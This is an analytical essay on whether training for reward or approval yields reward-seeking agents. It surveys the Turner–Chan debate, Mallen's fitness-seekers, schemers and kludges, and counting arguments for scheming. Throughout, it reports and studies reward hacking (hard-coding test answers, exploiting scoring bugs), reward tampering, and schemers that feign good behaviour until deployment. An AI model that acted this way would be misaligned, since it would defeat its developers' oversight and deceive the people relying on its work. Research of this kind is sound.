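Chan himself had described an extreme case, in which a learner that starts pessimistic about every action and always takes the one that looks best can receive a reward once and then repeat the same path forever. He expected existing techniques to fix many of these problems, for example by having the agent imitate humans first or by rewarding it for exploring.

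An agent might also avoid a reward on purpose. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner described an agent that has learned to seek raspberries, worth 1 point each, and faces a maze with a blueberry worth 100. It foresees that the update from getting the blueberry would make it want blueberries, so it stays out of the maze. Jacob Cannell replied that an agent able to predict the update could also predict the 100 points, and that any sensible planner would go for them. Another reader defended Turner, arguing that a planner's choices also depend on its learned values, which need not match the reward it predicts. Cannell's objection is strong against planners built to maximise predicted reward, but Turner's example requires an agent that already cares about raspberries and can act on that preference.

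Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration could explain why an agent would learn to value completing its tasks *instead of* reward. That would require reward to match task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. When raters regularly reward flawed work, the agent can find a difference between the two without discovering a 300-move glitch. Byrnes answered that if reward and task completion go together in the first few examples, the agent may come to want task completion, and may be capable enough to protect that goal by the time the two diverge.

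Christiano also replied to Turner more generally, arguing that a model's lower loss is, on its face, a strong reason to expect gradient descent to learn it over a model with a higher loss. (The *loss* is the number that training reduces, and here a lower loss roughly means more reward.) The glitch shows that the comparison has to use the data the agent actually collects. With that correction, the reply is convincing for common rater mistakes, which affect the loss throughout training, but weak for prizes the agent never finds. Christiano acknowledged elsewhere that explicitly optimising reward may do little better than a mixture of useful habits, in which case the difference in loss does not strongly predict which one gradient descent will learn.

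Turner has withdrawn one of his 2022 arguments against expecting reward-seeking. He had reasoned that it would have to take hold early in reinforcement learning, before the system knew anything about reward. But language models learn about reward during pretraining, so they can have thoughts about it from the start of reinforcement learning, and training can strengthen those thoughts. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce a system that reliably chooses a higher reward signal over completing its task.

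Language models often "reward hack", but Turner argues that nearly all the observed cases are unintended solutions, such as writing the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. A model can do this without caring about the reward signal, so these cases don't settle whether agents selected for approval will pursue approval, though some readers think they do. The cases still give some support to Chan's looser claim that selection for X produces agents that care about *things like* X, since passing the tests is much closer to what training rewarded than to what the developers wanted.

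### Whether broader training removes the split criterion

In the earlier example, 1,024 policies share the same training record but differ in ten new situations, each with two possible actions. If the company adds three of these situations to training, and the ratings determine what the assistant does in them, 128 policies remain. These policies still include every combination of actions in the other seven situations. The broader training has removed only the policies that went wrong in the situations it added.

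A broad set of tasks is enough to rule out many ordinary stand-ins. A fondness for puns, for example, causes trouble in eulogies, tax advice and medical questions, so almost any broad set will expose it. Turner's criterion departs from approval only when cheese-making arises after a certain date. In the calculation with a thousand stand-ins, its chance of surviving each new task this year is therefore 100% rather than 90%, whether 50 tasks are added or 5,000. Rebalancing can give more weight to photographs of cows on sand if the collection contains some, but it can't help here because this year's ratings include no examples of cheese-making from next year.

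Chan's argument also requires the rival policy to earn less reward, but a policy that follows the split criterion without acting on it early does not earn less. Christiano noted that his own version of the argument can be made for many values of X, because many of them correlate perfectly with reward on the training set.

Chan could reply that a network trained on fifty kinds of task may learn one general estimate of what people approve of, because that may be easier than learning a separate stand-in for approval in each task. A network with such an estimate may well use it at the dairy too. This is probably the best reason to expect approval-seeking there. But it depends on the general estimate being easier to learn, because the rewards in training would be the same either way.

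## The case that a selection argument needs a mechanism

A claim about what is easy for a network to learn is the kind of argument Turner asks for. He objects to predictions that infer an agent's goal from the reward without explaining how training would produce that goal. He uses *mechanism* to mean the causal chain through which training produces a behaviour. When Christiano described a lower loss as a mechanistic explanation of what gradient descent learns, Turner replied that it explains why a result should happen, not how, though he allowed that it might still be a good argument.

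### What "hard enough" leaves out

Chan's principle was about agents selected "hard enough" for X. Turner said he didn't know what "hard enough" meant, and that anyone who explained it would already be discussing mechanisms.

It could mean training until the policy can't improve any further. Some algorithms do guarantee the best possible policy in that limit. One that Turner discusses in *Reward is not the optimization target* is value iteration, which keeps a table of how good each situation is and repeatedly recalculates every entry:

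V(s) ← max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ V(s′)]

Here s′ is the situation that action a leads to, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose γ is 0.9, a joke earns a reward of 1 and cheese earns 1,000. Telling jokes forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Cheese 20 steps away is worth 1,000 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 122, so after enough recalculations the policy moves toward the cheese.

Value iteration uses the reward in every situation, including those the agent has never visited. It would therefore produce different policies for plain approval and the split criterion, which the updates that trained the joke-telling assistant cannot do. "Selected hard for approval" could describe either process. Turner argued that the guarantee depends on conditions no real agent meets, since an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

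Chan answered that developers who stop training early are still selecting. If they stop when a second measure of quality looks good, he argued, they select for the sum of the two measures. Turner disagreed, because no gradient flows through the second measure. Training twelve networks from different random seeds and keeping the best one supplies at most log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits of selection, while picking out a one-in-a-million trait takes about 20 bits. Gradient descent can adjust every weight at every step. The strength of selection therefore depends on whether developers are stopping training early, choosing among trained networks, or running gradient descent.

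### Equal selection pressure

Joke training selects for the split criterion exactly as strongly as for plain approval, because the two give the same scores. *Reward is not the optimization target* has a simpler example, in which an agent earns reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

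Turner's point was that any difference in likelihood between the outcomes has to come from something other than selection. Equal selection pressure doesn't make them equally likely, and he never suggested that half of all joke-tellers would turn to cheese. Treating every matching criterion as equally probable would be a counting argument, which needs its own justification.

The obvious candidate is complexity. Turner called this reply reasonable, but complexity has to be measured for the network, and that depends on what its weights already contain. To follow the split criterion, the assistant would need to detect the year, recognise a chance to make cheese and connect both to its choice of action. A language model may well have the first two abilities from pretraining, but joke training would do nothing to build the connection. This is a decent reason to doubt the cheese prediction, and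 it rests entirely on how learning works.

### Wolves with sniper rifles

Turner imagined a gunsmith who understands the basics of natural selection but knows little biology. The gunsmith reasons that a wolf with a sniper rifle would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, and concludes that wolves will develop rifles given enough time. He is right about the advantage, but no series of mutations leads from an ordinary wolf to an armed one, and he can't discover this without learning something about mutations, guns and how wolves live.

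The analogy shows that a trait can be beneficial even if selection has no path to it. Armed wolves would do better, but evolution can't produce them. The cheese example raises a different problem, because the cheese rule earns no more in training than plain approval does.

The analogy also doesn't show that approval-seeking is as hard for training to produce as a rifle is for evolution. Evolution can't build a rifle one part at a time, because half a rifle is no use to a wolf. But an assistant that guesses its raters' tastes slightly better gets slightly more reward, and the updates strengthen whatever made the difference. Training could therefore plausibly produce an assistant that can estimate approval. It is less clear that it would produce one that *aims* at approval, since an assistant that simply cares about good jokes could use the same estimate.

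*Reward is not the optimization target* also draws on human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, yet people don't generally try to have as many descendants as possible. Turner concluded that "selected for X, therefore pursues X" can't be valid as a general rule. This counterexample refutes a rule without exceptions, but Chan had claimed only that we should *expect* agents that care about *things like* X. Most people do care about sex and children, so human evolution arguably supports his weaker claim. That claim predicts much less, though. Someone who knew only that evolution had selected humans for reproduction would have had trouble predicting contraception.

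### Reward as a chisel

Turner compares reward to a chisel. In his view, each reward changes the computations that led to the rewarded action, and the network's habits build up from many such changes. To predict what goals an agent will develop, he would ask what it was computing when it was rewarded.

Turner describes a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin. At those moments the network is mostly processing the trash and the bin, so the updates strengthen responses such as grasping trash when it comes into view. Later the AI may work out that the button causes the updates. Turner sees no reason why the AI should then seize the button, because its past rewards never strengthened any thoughts about doing so.

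One objection is that the AI might have thought early on that putting trash away leads to reward, so that the updates strengthened this thought too. Turner replied that if the room is blue, the AI might just as well have thought that putting trash away leads to seeing a blue wall. But he also described a path to reward-seeking. Someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may strengthen that way of deciding, and gradually become a person who acts for the sake of reward.

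A 2025 experiment gives this account some support. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports that a model trained only on examples with honest final answers still became more likely to game the tests for its programs. Half of the reasoning traces in those examples mentioned a test case, and 32% stated an intention to pass the tests. One reader suggested that the model had a weaker prior over how to reason than over what to answer, so the training mainly changed its reasoning. Describing the model as "selected for honest answers" would therefore have been a poor guide to its behaviour. The result doesn't contradict the equal-feedback argument, because the training included the reasoning as well as the answers.

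Turner's view also yields predictions. His estimate of 2–5% for agents that decide mainly by reward would look badly wrong if most trained agents turned out to sacrifice their tasks for it. But his estimates are educated guesses by his own standard, since he didn't derive them from a model of training, and he said he could imagine changing his mind fairly easily.

Chan also wanted more detailed models of what happens inside agents, but he doubted that anyone could yet use them to shape an agent's values reliably. Shard theory had no precise definition of a shard. He also pointed to small networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by combining waves. When four networks were trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds, three relied on four main wave frequencies and the other on three. If chance partly determines the internal method for such a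 simple task, forecasting a joke-teller's values from its reward history will be very difficult. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a later commenter called the theory incomplete rather than wrong, and thought its use so far had probably caused more mistakes than progress.

### Loss functions and goals

Two months before the exchange with Chan, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, had argued in *Four usages of "loss" in AI* (2022) that researchers use "loss" in four ways. They use it for the computation that runs during training, for the mathematical function behind that computation, for a function that represents a goal, and for something agents want to minimise. Turner would stop saying that loss functions represent goals. If a developer announced a loss function perfectly aligned with the goal of writing good novels, Turner would ask what he should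 expect to see. The claim might mean that good novels receive a low loss, or that an agent trying to lower its loss would write good novels, but we can't infer from either what a network trained on that function will want.

Even "wants to minimise loss" is ambiguous, because an agent might want a low number in the computer's memory or to make accurate predictions. One joke-teller could care about the stored score and another about amusing the raters, and they could earn identical scores until the first got a chance to edit its own.

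One commenter defended the usual vocabulary, arguing that if a programmer wants an AI that does X and gets one that tries to do the opposite, it helps to know whether the training rewarded the wrong behaviour or rewarded the right behaviour and still produced the wrong motive. A better reward function would help only in the first case. Turner answered that people could just say which bad actions the training rewarded. The two seem to disagree mostly about words. If the joke company ended up with a cheese-maker, its rewards would have been right everywhere they applied, so a better way of scoring the same jokes would not have helped.

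A researcher from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) raised a more serious challenge in the same discussion. The researcher agreed that thinking about how each update shapes a network is worthwhile, but said its value depends on whether it predicts behaviour better than existing methods do. If it does, it should be useful for today's language models as well as for future agents, and the researcher wanted to see posts and experiments that showed this.

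### An argument that cuts both ways

Turner aimed his argument at people who expect agents trained on approval to mislead their raters or seize control of their reward. It applies equally to developers who expect good behaviour. If a million good jokes don't show that the assistant will pursue approval at the dairy, they don't show that it will be honest or careful there either. Anyone who uses the split criterion to dismiss Cotra's takeover scenario can't offer the assistant's clean record as proof that it is safe.

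Some of Turner's conclusions in 2022 went further than this argument supports. He wrote that any reasoning based on agents optimising reward was suspect until someone found other support for it, which follows from the argument. But he also wrote that, without a specific story of how training would cause it, agents taking over their own reward signal had never been a high-probability problem. That conclusion also requires the premise that outcomes nobody has explained are improbable. The same premise would count against expecting an assistant to stay honest in every new situation, because nobody has fully explained how training would produce that.

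Gradient descent might plausibly find a system that reasons about how to get a low loss, or one that nobody could describe as pursuing goals at all. ARC's researcher planned for both possibilities. ARC was looking for ways of training AI for which nobody could tell a plausible story about the system ending up trying to kill people, so a safety plan that failed in either case was not good enough. The researcher admitted that most people considered ARC's aim hopeless.

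### Ordinary generalisation

Turner's argument may seem to prove too much, because networks routinely generalise successfully. A classifier that recognises new cats and one that labels them all lorries can receive identical feedback on a set of training photographs, yet real classifiers recognise most new cats. If identical feedback made prediction impossible, nobody could have predicted that they would.

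The ARC researcher described a way to predict a model's behaviour without following individual updates. To guess how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, will respond to a new piece of text, the researcher asks what the best prediction of the next word would be if the text came from the training distribution, given the model's knowledge and reasoning ability. In the researcher's experience this generally works well, and many apparent failures make sense after a closer look at the training data. The researcher also argued that low loss across a broad range of training environments gives some initial reason to expect low loss in others.

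Turner can accept all this, because none of it follows from selection alone. People learned that classifiers recognise new cats by testing them on new cats, and those results are evidence about how such networks learn. But this weakens his demand for a mechanism. Farmers bred better cattle before anyone understood genes, and an engineer can similarly make a sensible forecast from the record of similar networks without knowing the causal chain inside any of them.

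The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how closely the new situation resembles those in the record, and we can't use selection for approval to judge whether the dairy is similar enough.

### What has changed since 2022

Turner has moved somewhat towards Chan's view. In December 2025 he reviewed his earlier claims in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, and gave two reasons for thinking reward-seeking more likely, besides what language models already know about reward from pretraining. He worries that they also learn from their training text that smart AIs chase reward, and later behave that way themselves. He also thinks it would be easy to make a language model prioritise reward, because giving models chosen priorities has proved easier than he expected. All three reasons are claims about mechanisms, so he changed his mind in the way he had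 recommended.

He has also said what would refute his prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward-seeker by itself. A published result would have to show a system that, across varied tasks, chooses reward over completing its task more than 70% of the time when the two conflict. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, and the behaviour would have to come from standard training, not from instructions or demonstrations.

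As evidence for his view, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. Turner acknowledges that this tests only for tampering. An agent might choose every action to get reward without changing the reward function, and he knows of no reliable way to test for that.

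Some readers of the post doubted that the distinction matters much. One argued that an AI that games its tasks behaves almost exactly like one that wants reward, except when it can overwrite the stored reward number. Another thought that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, wanted to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what training rewards than to what people intend. This reader expected a stronger version of that tendency to be unsafe for much the same reasons as pure reward-seeking. If so, Chan's looser claim about agents that care about things like X may be enough to justify the worry.

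Chan does not appear to have revised the selection argument in print. He co-wrote a 2025 report for METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes models from several developers that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models could identify this as something users wouldn't want. Chan had predicted roughly this behaviour in 2022, but someone who thinks of reward as a chisel would also predict it if similar shortcuts had earned reward in training.

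## The case that selection narrows the field and the learner's biases decide the rest

A model that exploits a bug in its scoring code might want reward for its own sake, it might want power and expect a high score to help it get power, or it might have no aim beyond a habit of writing expected answers into programs. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, developed the behavioural selection model with Buck Shlegeris to predict which motives training is likely to produce, and they published it in December 2025. Like Chan, Mallen expects training to remove motives that lead to badly scored behaviour. But when several motives lead to the same behaviour, selection can't favour one over another, so in those cases he considers how the network learns, as Turner would.

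### From actions to influence

Mallen draws a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, showing what a cognitive pattern's actions can bring about. For a coding agent, the main chain is

code written → tests passed → reward → the pattern's influence in deployment → long-term power

Suppose the agent has to write a function that sorts dates, and one of the 20 tests contains an error. A pattern that leads the agent to write correct code passes 19 tests, while one that leads it to copy the expected answers passes all 20, so the second earns more reward and the updates strengthen it more. Applying the model means estimating how much influence each candidate pattern would have in deployment as a result of the actions it prompts in training. Mallen calls this the pattern's *fit* and hypothesises that patterns with higher fit are more likely to drive behaviour after release.

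A simplified formula, which is not part of Mallen's model, shows what selection can and can't settle. For two patterns competing to control the agent,

odds after training = odds before training × (relative fitness)^(number of tasks)

If one pattern's odds relative to another grow by 1% with every task, they grow about 21,000-fold over 1,000 tasks. A pattern that started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against it would be as likely as the other after about 700 tasks. But if both patterns produce the same actions, and nothing else separates them, their relative fitness is 1 and the odds don't change.

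### Three kinds of agent with the same record

Mallen identifies three families of motive that are about equally fit. *Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. *Schemers* want something that comes after influence, and seek influence as a means to it. *Kludges* are patchworks of motives from earlier in the chain, such as passing tests or pleasing the user, that together produce behaviour that earns high reward. A model with any of these motives would copy the answer to the faulty test.

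An agent that just wants to write correct code would fail that test, so it is slightly less fit. With perfect tests, it would do as well as the others. Developers can also narrow the gap with *inoculation prompting*, which instructs the model during training to exploit flaws in the scoring, so that an obedient agent exploits them too.

A fitness-seeker trained on jokes works out which joke will score best and tells it. This is roughly the agent Chan expected. At the dairy it would look for whatever counts as a good score there, which makes it the closest of the three to an agent that follows plain approval everywhere. But fitness-seekers can differ among themselves. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from January 2026, Mallen describes one that wants reward for the whole episode and another that wants only the *return* on its current action, which is the sum of the rewards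 that follow, with later ones discounted:

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode. Without discounting, every action's return equals that reward, so the two agents behave identically. They could behave differently if a long series of actions would let them seize control of the reward system. The first agent would choose actions that work together, while the second would choose each action for that action's own return and might have little reason to make it support the others.

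Another fitness-seeker wants to remain influential in deployment, even if that means getting less reward. Developers might distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an *honest test*, in which they give the AI full control over its own training in an isolated container and truthfully tell it so. A reward-seeker that believed them would set its reward to the maximum, while the influence-seeker would behave well because developers don't deploy models that fail such tests.

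A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, including making as much cheese as possible. It might tell good jokes up to some point and make cheese afterwards, like an agent that follows Turner's criterion, but it has no fixed date for the change. It switches when it judges that telling jokes no longer helps it make cheese, so a good enough opportunity during training would make it switch early.

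A kludge might combine a fondness for puns, a habit of flattering raters and a tendency to mention cats. What it does at the dairy depends on which of these the dairy triggers. For example, it might compliment the farmer and let the milk spoil. Mallen thinks a kludge is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently, because training tuned its motives to familiar situations. A kludge could also include a habit of making cheese. A split criterion would then describe the agent's behaviour even though nothing in the network represented it. But joke training never rewards making cheese, so the habit would have to come from pretraining or be a by-product of something else.

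### Whether a fitness-seeker changes after training

Christiano and Ngo disagreed about what a reward-seeker would do in an episode that nobody scores, and Mallen accepts that this is ambiguous. Developers may resolve the ambiguity by continuing to train the agent in deployment. If they don't, its behaviour depends on how it treats the possibility that it is still in training.

A *conditioning* fitness-seeker always acts as though it is in training, however strong the evidence against this. It imagines the most likely way that its situation could be a training episode and does what would score well there. A *non-conditioning* one gives its desire for a good score less weight as it becomes more confident that training is over, which leaves more room for its other motives. (This is a different condition from Christiano's.)

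Suppose an agent gives a weight of 10 to scoring well and a weight of 2 to making cheese. At the dairy, it thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in training. If it doesn't condition on being in training, the weight on scoring well falls to 1 and it makes cheese. If it does, that weight stays at 10 and it does whatever raters would reward.

Mallen gives one reason to expect conditioning, which is that an agent that doesn't condition will sometimes mistake training for deployment, slack off and lose reward. But he adds that this pressure may be weak if the agent is never as confident of being deployed during training as it will be in actual deployment. Suppose that, throughout training, the agent in the example puts the chance that it is in training at 50% or higher. Its desire for a good score then always has a weight of at least 5, which exceeds 2, so it behaves exactly like a conditioning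 agent until it reaches the dairy. Great confidence that training has ended is an out-of-distribution situation. A fitness-seeker will therefore behave in deployment much as it did in training only if it extends its goal in one particular way, which the feedback does not necessarily favour.

The agent's other motives aren't necessarily bad. A non-conditioning fitness-seeker with some decent values might do better work once it believed nobody was scoring it.

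### What the learner favours anyway

When patterns are equally fit, the outcome depends on what Mallen calls *implicit priors*, the learning process's biases toward some patterns over others. One of these is a bias toward simplicity. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies in every context, so every kind of task can strengthen the same pattern. A kludge has separate parts for different contexts, so training it to write a eulogy doesn't strengthen the part that handles questions about cats.

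Another consideration against schemers is that they need extra reasoning, roughly "do well in training only because it serves my long-term goal, and stop when it doesn't". Mallen suggests that the second half may atrophy if training never uses it, leaving a fitness-seeker. The cheese clause in Turner's criterion looks vulnerable for the same reason, since no joke ever triggers it.

I find this plausible but incomplete. The updates don't weaken a computation just because it never affects an action. Something else has to weaken it, such as regularisation or later learning that reuses the same weights. A schemer also has to check for better opportunities during training, even if it never finds any, and the time this takes might reduce its reward.

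Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two ways training can disfavour a trait. Some traits matter because they affect how much reward a model earns. A simpler goal, for instance, might take up fewer parameters, leaving more for the rewarded task, such as telling good jokes. Others matter as *extra criteria*, which the learner favours even when the reward is the same. Only the extra criteria are inductive biases in the usual sense. Hubinger suggested to Carlsmith that the two framings were equivalent, but Carlsmith wasn't convinced that this made the distinction irrelevant. He compares training to a buyer who is determined to find the cheapest house but also has other, poorly understood preferences, and he would predict the buyer's choice mainly from the price.

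In Turner's example both houses are listed at the same price, but the policies that implement the two criteria might still earn slightly different rewards. A network that keeps checking the date and watching for milk has a little less capacity left for jokes. In a large language model this difference could be too small to matter, and the extra criteria would then decide which policy is learned.

### What the model leaves out

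In a 2026 clarification, Mallen wrote that he should have said more about what his model omits. The most important omission is reflection. An agent that thinks about its own motives may change them, and he allows that this could be the main influence on what AIs end up wanting. The model also omits many of the concrete ways a motive can first arise, so a pattern that is very fit in the model may be one that training never reaches, like the glitch in Turner's StarCraft example.

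Mallen also points out that culture explains much of the human motivation that selection among our ancestors does not, and he expects something similar for AIs once they can share memories and go on learning. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) describes one way this might happen. One copy of an AI acquires an ambitious goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it an ambitious task, and passes the goal on to other copies through shared memory. An assistant could therefore finish training with no particular attitude to cheese and develop one later, while working at the dairy.

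### Counting goals

If we know little about a learner's biases, we can count the possibilities. Carlsmith considers an AI that has goals, understands its own training and earns high reward. If it isn't a schemer, its goal has to be fairly specific. A joke-teller, for example, would have to want good jokes, high ratings or something closely tied to them. A schemer could want almost anything beyond the current episode, as long as doing well in training is a good way to get it. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

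Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because it treats every individual model as equally likely. He compares it to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob's city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a count favours Chinese food, but Bob may prefer Mexican. If we don't know his tastes, we may be inclined to spread our guesses more evenly over the types of food than over the restaurants.

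The count also doesn't account for how powerful training is. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of candidates, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel this advantage, and a very large run may include more than a million. But extra steps only remove schemers if something in training pushes against them, and nothing does if they earn the same reward as other models and the learner has no bias either way.

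Carlsmith does find one version of the argument persuasive, though he calls it hazy. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model trained by standard methods on varied, long tasks. He admits that the argument is informal, but it depends partly on how many goals would lead a model to scheme. He wouldn't worry, for example, about a model that plays along in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since very few goals would lead to that.

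This argument gives Turner's cheese prediction little support, because the endless split criteria lead to different choices at the dairy, and cheese is only one of them. Schemers' goals differ just as much, but the same intermediate steps, such as gaining power and avoiding modification, would serve many of them. Counting therefore gives more support to a prediction that the agent will seek power than to a prediction about any particular odd goal.

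### The same count applied to ordinary learning

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. Far more networks fit the training examples without generalising than fit them and generalise, because a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that doesn't can do anything on other inputs.

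They illustrate this with a network that Caballero and colleagues trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. If every function that fits the 992 examples were equally likely, the network would get a new sum right about once in 20,000 attempts. In fact, networks trained this way do generalise to new sums, even though bad solutions exist. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect in training but close to chance on new data, and found them near the good solutions that ordinary training reaches.

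Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every outcome equal probability when we have no reason to favour any. They also doubt that an AI has a separate inner goal to draw at random from a list, because they see talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If it searched through vastly more plans, they expect it would pick something like endlessly cleaning the operating theatre and never operating, rather than a plot to blackmail the administrators. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

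Carlsmith answered that people do represent some goals explicitly and act on them, as when he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there. He also denied that we can learn much about schemers from the success of ordinary generalisation. Suppose that Bob's city has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses, and we learn that he played golf last week. Counting venues would have led us to expect a trip to the cinema, but knowing that he played golf doesn't tell us where he eats. The evidence about generalisation counts against scheming only if someone identifies what the learner prefers and shows that schemers lack it.

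Carlsmith seems right about this. Testing a network on examples held out of training will catch one that has only memorised its training examples. A schemer would pass, because it pursues the same goal on the new examples and good answers still serve that goal. But Belrose and Pope have shown that a large count can be a very poor guide to what training produces, and the hazy argument still uses a count to single out scheming as a possibility to worry about. A figure of 0.1% needs more support than that, and they offered some, including a claim that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, which would count against a sudden switch at the dairy.

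### What to count

Hubinger objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions, meaning complete lists of inputs and their outputs, when they should have counted the programs that compute them. Many programs can compute the same function, and a simple function is computed by more programs because it leaves more of the program free to vary.

Suppose that we pick a 1,000-bit program at random and that the training data are points on a line. Specifying the line takes 50 bits and the other 950 can be anything, so 2⁹⁵⁰ programs produce the line. Memorising the points takes 300 bits, which leaves 700 for everything else, including any behaviour on new points, so at most 2⁷⁰⁰ programs memorise them. Programs that produce the line therefore outnumber those that memorise the points by a factor of at least 2²⁵⁰, so we should expect a program that fits the data to generalise successfully.

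One of the essay's authors replied that this describes an idealised learner that nobody could build, and that there was no reason to expect gradient descent to resemble it. Hubinger agreed that one should use whichever prior comes closest to real networks, but said it was hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties.

In a later comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument. Specifying "the goal is helpfulness" takes more bits than specifying "the goal is" and letting the agent read whatever is in the next slot. If naming helpfulness takes 50 bits and the reasoning that makes a schemer behave well takes s bits, random-goal schemers outnumber helpful agents by a factor of 2^(50 − s). Byrnes thinks s would be close to zero, because a powerful AI would already have the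 necessary planning ability for other reasons. He agreed that counting gives negligible evidence about systems that can't scheme.

Carlsmith himself guesses that training favours non-schemers over schemers. Both need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, so a schemer saves only the few bits it takes to point at one of them. He expects the schemer's extra reasoning, which takes more bits and time and lowers performance, to outweigh that saving.

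The choice of what to count can change the answer. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. We can't tell which answer is correct without knowing how the line was drawn.

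One reader replied that friendly goals would make up a tiny share of almost any space one might choose. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. A vanishingly small fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, the author noted, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author accepted that counts are some evidence, but thought they deserve less weight the further they are from how developers train these systems.

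In CoinRun, agents had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level. One reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that moving the coin to random positions in about 2% of training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin. Astronomically many strange rules also fit those episodes, but the agent didn't learn any of them. Another reader maintained that even after weighting for networks' biases, most ways to do well in training are not what he would want. The reviewer answered that this argument would also rule out helpful assistants that follow instructions in languages they were never trained to follow them in. That seems a fair reply to anyone who expects generalisation to fail by default. But the random positions separated the coin from the end of the level, and no joke told this year can separate plain approval from Turner's rule.

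## Do a network's built-in biases rule out the odd criterion?

No joke can separate the two criteria, so whatever separates them must come from the network and how it learns. The hopeful argument is that neural networks favour simple functions, and the split criterion is plain approval plus an extra clause about dates and cheese, so training will leave the clause out. Experiments support this for a clause as arbitrary as Turner's. They are less encouraging when a stand-in for approval is simpler than approval itself, or when the clause relies on a distinction the network already makes.

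### Random weights and simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this preference in networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so any function the network might compute can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers measured each function's complexity by how much its string could be compressed. A string of 128 zeros shrinks to almost nothing, while a string of coin flips hardly shrinks.

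They then set the weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function each setting computed. For a function f with complexity K, the probability followed an upper limit of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants. In the more strongly biased networks a was close to 1, so each extra bit of complexity roughly halved the probability.

This bias carried over to trained networks. The researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance on the test half. The networks did much better when the true function was simple. To check that the bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. The networks then made significantly more mistakes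 on simple functions. On very complex functions, both kinds of network did poorly.

Suppose the cheese clause adds 20 bits to the rule for plain approval. If the bias halves a rule's probability with each extra bit, Turner's criterion would be about a million (2²⁰) times less likely than plain approval. But there are also about a million different 20-bit clauses. If all of them fitted the training record, together they would be about as likely as plain approval. Mingard and colleagues found the same balance in their random networks. Simple and complex functions turned up about equally often overall, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit while the probability of each one halves. The total for the joke-teller would be smaller, because many of the clauses would spoil some of this year's jokes. Still, the bias is a much better reason to rule out the cheese clause than to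 rule out every odd clause.

A preference for simplicity can also make a network leave out conditions that people want in a rule. When 1,000 networks were trained on the same function from different starting weights, the function they most often learned was typically simpler than the true one. Suppose people welcome a joke about the dead man at his wake but not during the funeral service, and training includes neither occasion. A network with a strong preference for simple rules might treat the joke the same way at both.

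A bias towards simplicity therefore helps only when the right answer is also simple. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that a bias towards simple functions improves predictions on structured data but probably makes them worse on more random data. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, estimates each update from a small sample of the data.) If patterns in the world tend to be simple, a learner that favours simple predictions will often be right. But Carlsmith sees no "true goal" in the world for a simple goal to match, so this explanation for the bias doesn't carry over easily to an AI's goals.

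### What counts as simple

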